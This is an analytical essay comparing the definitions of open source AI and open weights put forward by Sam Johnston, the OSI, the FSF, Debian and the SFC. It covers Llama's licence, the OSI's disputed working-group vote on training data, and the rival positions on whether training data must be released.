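| Model | Open source by Johnston's tests? | Open weight under the OWD? | G7 label |
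|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | No, because of licence and data | No | Weights Available AI |
| Muse Glimmer | No, because of data | Yes | Open Weights AI |
| Muse Spark Open | No, because of licence and data | Apparently not | Weights Available AI |
| Model trained on Common Crawl, under Apache 2.0 | Yes, under the compromise | Yes | Open Source AI, possibly with Open Data |

The G7 and the OWD set almost the same minimum requirement for "open weight", a licence without restrictions on use. The G7 also asks for the code that runs the model, a requirement missing from Johnston's draft. They differ on where "open weight" ends and "Open Source AI" begins. Under the G7's scheme, a hospital that published everything except its patients' records could call its model "Open Source AI", but Johnston would object to that label.

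The ministers' paper mentions neither Johnston nor the OWD, and Meeker had suggested much the same licence rule three years earlier, so the similarity is not evidence that Johnston influenced the ministers. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* reports that the OSI contributed to the ministers' paper.

Johnston ignored the distinction between "open weights" and "weights available" in 2024 but adopted it in 2025. The models in RedMonk's sample that were not closed were split equally between the two categories. RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the usual term, because no major competitive model meets the G7's conditions for open source AI. It welcomes this because companies could then advertise their openness without weakening the meaning of "open source". The Alliance had given a similar reason for the OWD, which was meant to reduce the pressure to stretch the older term.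 Muse Spark Open suggests that companies may stretch "open weights" instead.

### Reception and the value of a label

A March 2026 copy of the Open Source Alliance's repository still contained only the draft, a year after the promised date for the final version.

The few people who commented on the draft were friendly. Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, told Bridgwater that defining openness separately for data, weights and other components was more practical than having a small group define open source AI as a whole. Brock also argued that legal obstacles to sharing data should not affect what counts as open, which supports Johnston against the OSI. Belshaw, who has worked at Mozilla, thought the OWD "perhaps a better approach" than the OSI's definition because weights interest Belshaw more than data, a reason Johnston would be unlikely to accept.

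A more basic objection is that developers will use Llama whatever anyone calls it. Johnston conceded this in 2024, when he compared the model to "advanced alien technology you can bring in-house" and told his readers they would use it despite the terms. The Open Source Alliance also noted that proprietary software is still widely used. There is little sign that the right label changes what companies do. Meta gave its smaller 2026 model an open source licence and its larger one a restricted licence, but still called the larger one "open-weight".

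The "open source" label matters more to people who rely on it so that they don't have to read the licence, such as an engineer at an electric company who wants a model to help balance the grid. Developers who have read and accepted the licence don't need a label.

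## How Johnston's view compares with the OSI, the FSF, Debian and Software Freedom Conservancy

None of these groups would call Llama open source. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) and Software Freedom Conservancy, two American non-profits, both defend the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Debian Free Software Guidelines contain the two rules against discrimination that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) later adopted. In early 2025 the FSF found that the Llama 3.1 licence was not a free software licence, and the OSI publicly agreed. At a public question session in October 2024, OSI board member Pamela Chestek said that if a system has a commercial limitation, "that's just not open source", and that nobody needs to ask about its data (Brockmeier 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, LWN).

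Johnston and the four organisations disagree about models that have a free licence but lack their training data. Johnston wants data that anyone can obtain, while the OSI accepts a detailed description of the data. The FSF asks for more than Johnston, Debian has not decided, and Bradley Kuhn of SFC thinks it is too early to write a definition.

### Johnston's charge against the OSI

Gall reports that Johnston's October 2024 essay, which said the OSI "lacks competence", also complained that it was forcing through a redefinition of open source "that everybody else hates". That is an exaggeration, since the OSI says the definition's endorsers at launch included the Mozilla Foundation, the Linux company SUSE and Common Crawl, whose archive is Johnston's main example of acceptable data. Shuji Sado and Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, also endorsed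 it, although both had wanted a separate label for models released with their data.

In *The Missing Third Leg*, Johnston accused the OSI of "corporate capture" by sponsors such as Cisco and Google, and said it had apparently decided the data question in advance. His evidence was that someone at the first public meeting, in January 2024, had already asked whether a detailed description of the data might be enough. But asking that question doesn't show that the OSI had settled it. Johnston also had GPT-4o search the transcripts for signs of predetermined positions, which made it likely to find some. His analysis of the OSI's vote on the data is more substantial.

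### The recount of the working-group votes

In February 2024 the OSI asked groups of volunteers to examine four systems: the language models Llama 2, Pythia and BLOOM, and OpenCV, an image-analysis library. Members voted separately on whether people need each component to use, study, modify and share the system, so one member could cast up to four votes for training data. The OSI added up the votes, compared each component's total with the average, and classed training data as "maybe required". It then left training data out of the requirements in its next draft. The OSI admits that it drew the line between "maybe required" and "likely required" arbitrarily.

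In September, in the discussion under the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, Johnston wrote that 16 experts had voted 27 times for requiring training data. The reply from the OSI's side gave the total as 20. Johnston then counted by hand and got 28:

| Needed in order to | BLOOM group | OpenCV group | Llama 2 group | Pythia group | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
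| Study it | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Modify it | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Share it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All votes | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 28 |

The columns do add up to 28, so his earlier figure of 27 seems to have been a slip. But this total counts votes, not people. Of the 32 members the OSI lists in the four groups, 15 thought that studying a system requires its training data and 6 thought that modifying it does. Even on Johnston's count, no majority of the members asked for the data.

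Negative votes probably explain at least part of the lower total of 20. Only members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 for "not required", and the OSI subtracted these votes from the combined total. Johnston called this a "superpower" to erase other people's votes. Two of the group's eight members worked for Meta, and Johnston said one of them, a lawyer, always voted against requiring data.

However, Zacchiroli cancelled 49 votes across all components, more than the 43 cancelled by everyone else combined. He was startled to read this, and replied that he had consistently voted to require training data for study and modification. Both accounts can be true, because his negative votes may have concerned other components, or the freedoms to use and share. If Johnston read the spreadsheet correctly, Meta's lawyer did work against the data requirement, but that doesn't show that Meta decided the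 outcome.

The Open Source Initiative calls the extra option an oversight that nobody noticed until September. It says it removed the negative votes, recounted and got the same results. Johnston's figures support this for training data. The 27 components in his list average just under 20 votes each, and "maybe required" covered totals from the average up to 1.5 times that, or about 29. Training data, with 28 votes, falls just inside that range. Johnston noted that counting training and testing data together would add four votes, which would put it above the range.

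He also complained that the OSI treated code and training data unequally. It made "training, validation and testing code" compulsory, although this received 25 votes in his count, fewer than training data. But his list has a separate entry for "training code", with 13 votes. The OSI's side put code well ahead, at roughly double the data's 20 votes, which suggests that it had added the two entries together.

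Johnston then used k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups with similar values. In *We heard you*, he prefers two groups because the decision is yes or no. In his results, training data falls in "yes" with two groups, "maybe" with three, and "lean yes" with four or five.

The vote was too close to settle the matter, and hardly anyone in the discussion thought a vote should settle it. Johnston compared it to voting the butter out of a pound cake. Zacchiroli considered the exclusion of data a political decision, which the OSI was entitled to make as long as it didn't claim that the working groups had reached consensus. The OSI conceded that they hadn't. It said that the process was meant to be inclusive rather than democratic, and that the vote had only supplied a hypothesis to test, namely that a definition could leave out the data and still exclude Llama.

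Volunteers tested this on 13 systems, though most of the volunteers couldn't find enough documentation to finish. The OSI concluded that the hypothesis held, and noticed that the developers who released their training code were also the ones who released their data. That weakens its case for the exemption. If the systems that passed came with their data, requiring it would have excluded few of them, perhaps only Pythia, whose data faced a legal challenge. The exemption was mainly for systems that people might build later, for instance in medicine.

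### The OSI's defence and its work since

The OSI says it first planned to finish its definition in 2025, but the organisations it consulted feared that European regulators would write their own by then. At the October session, board member Sayeed Choudhury said that regulators had started to use the term "open-source AI" without defining it, and asked who was better placed to define it than the OSI. Gaël Blondelle added that the OSI would have lost ground on its software definition if it had not defined open-source AI. Chestek said that the critics agreed with the principles and disputed only the implementation, which she expected to change.

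Amanda Brock of OpenUK told Gall that a definition that keeps changing is of little use to lawmakers, and that nobody had needed to define "open source cloud" either. Johnston can't use the second argument, since he once tried to found a body to define "Open Cloud". He objects to what the OSI put in this definition, not to defining such terms.

In its statement on Llama's licence, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) sharply criticised "a couple of individuals", whom it didn't name. It said they had mixed up their criticism of OSAID with Meta's misuse of the term, and were thereby supporting Meta's open-washing. The OSI is right that Meta's misuse is older than OSAID and wasn't caused by it, but people can object to both, as Johnston did, without helping Meta. In November 2024, zack (2024) made a milder and more convincing version of the complaint in *Don't get all the hate*, a reader's comment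 on LWN. zack pictured Meta and similar companies "eating tons of popcorn" while free software advocates fought each other and the companies lobbied regulators for their own definition.

The dispute carried over into the OSI's board election in early 2025. FOSS Force reports that the OSI disqualified several candidates who opposed OSAID, and that some members called the election unfair. Stefano Maffulli later resigned as the OSI's head, and some people blame the election for his resignation.

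The OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), published in September, still requires "either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was built". Its author, Katie Steen-James, says that open weights give people some of the four freedoms, and only to a degree, while open source AI gives them all four "without restriction". Her example is a study of OLMo in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget them. She says they could do this because they had the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. This supports Johnston's rule, because researchers with only a detailed account of the data could not have run the same experiment.

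The post uses "open-weight" for any model whose weights people can download, whatever restrictions the licence imposes. Johnston used the term this way in 2024, but his Open Weight Definition defines it differently.

The OSI may still change its position. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced small meetings on the future of OSAID in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. On 10 November, when the OSI wrote about the first meeting, its website still presented OSAID 1.0 as the current definition.

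### The FSF and data that nobody may share

The FSF announced in October 2024 that it was working on criteria for free machine learning applications, meaning programs together with the models they rely on. It had already concluded that an application is free only if its training data and the scripts that process the data also respect the four freedoms, so an application that comes without its data is nonfree, whatever licence covers the weights.

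The FSF did consider the hospital that can't publish its patients' records. It accepted that developers may have good moral reasons to withhold such data, and that people may be justified in using the resulting application for something as important as diagnosing disease. But it would still call the application nonfree. This is a better answer than the OSI's, because the FSF doesn't have to stretch its definition to approve of a useful system. Johnston's rule would also keep the application from being called open source, but he put more effort into arguing that patients could consent.

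The FSF's standard is harder to meet than Johnston's compromise on public data. If data has to respect all four freedoms, a model trained on an ordinary web crawl seems to fail, since most web pages have no open licence. Very few models could pass, so slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source work in organisations, call the FSF and SFC's vision "aspirational". The same slides report the opposite criticism, that OSAID is too strict. Thousands of people have made new versions of Llama without its training code, so these critics think nobody needs the code to build on a model.

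### Debian and the right to redistribute

Debian has a more practical problem, because it has to decide which files to put on its servers. The archive section called main holds only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). The contrib section holds free software that depends on something outside main, and non-free holds software that fails the guidelines but that Debian may legally distribute.

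In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed a formal resolution on AI models. Under the proposal, a model released under a free licence but without its original training data or training program would not comply with the DFSG, so it could not enter main. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, before Debian's developers could vote. Their 2026 vote on AI was about contributions written with its help. Debian therefore has no official position on whether a model must be released with its training data to comply with the DFSG.

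Zhou had been making the case for years. He was a member of the OSI's Llama 2 group and coined the name "ToxicCandy" for models that look free but lack their data. A reply under *The Missing Third Leg*, evidently by Zhou because its author claims the term, warned that if the company behind such a model goes out of business, nobody else can reproduce the model to keep maintaining it. This matters to Debian because its volunteers look after programs long after the original authors have lost interest.

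In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, Johnston argued for public data and suggested that Debian could put models trained on openly licensed data in main, and those trained on merely public data in contrib or non-free. The supporter of the compromise who warned about redistribution rights replied that this wouldn't work because Debian could not host such data even in non-free, and contrib was "not even an option".

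The objection is about the data rather than the model. Debian could still put the weights alone in its non-free section if their licence allows it, because software there doesn't need source code. Everything in main must come with its source, so if the data is the source, as Johnston says, a model trained on Common Crawl could not enter main. Johnston would then call a model open source that Debian would not call free, although the two labels have nearly always gone together until now.

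Johnston answered that Debian has compromised before. In 2022 its developers voted to include proprietary firmware, the low-level software that hardware needs to work, in the official installer. "If they can stomach it to avoid irrelevance, so can we," he wrote. But Debian put the firmware in its own section and still didn't call it free. That is a precedent for distributing models without their data under a separate name, which is closer to Johnston's proposal for "Open Source AI Lite".

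### Kuhn's case for waiting

Kuhn, a policy fellow at SFC, published *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) three days after the OSI released its definition. He objects first that the definition requires too little of the training data for the public to reproduce the scientific process by which developers build a model. Johnston argues from the freedom to modify and Kuhn from reproducibility, but both would require data.

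His second objection is that the OSI acted too soon. In 2024 it had a "tiny sample set" of generative AI systems to look at, so it was likely to accept whatever the first companies happened to do. The OSI's records support him. Its board insisted on a definition that some existing systems met, and its volunteers struggled to check even 13 systems. Kuhn would have preferred the OSI to publish recommendations and postpone the definition. The OSPO Alliance's slides quote a critic from the same camp who expects a reasonable answer to take "at least a decade".

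The OSI replies that regulators and companies would not have waited a decade. It also says that version 1.0 can be revised, but a loose rule is hard to tighten later, as Karsten Wade warned. Recommendations would have informed regulators without giving companies a label.

Johnston wanted to move faster than Kuhn. Although he asked the OSI to delay its release candidate, he also offered it a version with training data, which he thought could launch on time. His own group published a draft definition of open weights within three months of OSAID.

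Kuhn's third objection is that the OSI left out users and the people whose work goes into the training data. He wants free software activists to ask these people what "open source" means to them and how they feel about companies training on their work. The OSI's list of interested parties included "subjects", meaning people whom AI affects, such as content creators. The OSI also says that nearly all its volunteers were subjects, but by that measure almost anyone with a public web page is a subject. The affiliations it gives for the 32 working-group members are mostly technology companies, universities, research institutes and public bodies, and none is an organisation of artists or writers. Creative Commons, which writes licences for creative work, sent someone to a workshop on training data in October 2024, but the OSI had already published its release candidate by then.

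Kuhn and Johnston differ most on this point. Johnston compares a model to an artist who looks at the Mona Lisa and carries its lessons into later work, and he thinks any one work leaves a trace too small to detect in a model trained on so much. He expected Common Crawl to collect his own post and didn't mind. His compromise would let developers train, without asking permission, on everything people have put on the public web. It protects the people who use a model but does nothing for the writers and artists on Kuhn's list, some of whom may object strongly to such training.

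### The five positions

The last column concerns a model whose weights are under a free licence but whose training data is withheld.

| | May the licence restrict use? | Must the training data be released? | Name for a weights-only release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | No | Yes, but public data is enough | Open weight |
| OSI | No | No, a detailed description can replace it | Open weight |
| FSF | No | Yes, and it must respect the four freedoms | Nonfree |
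| Debian | Not in main | Undecided; Zhou's withdrawn proposal said yes | No official name |
| SFC | No | Yes, in Kuhn's view, but a definition is premature | No name of its own, but not "open source" |
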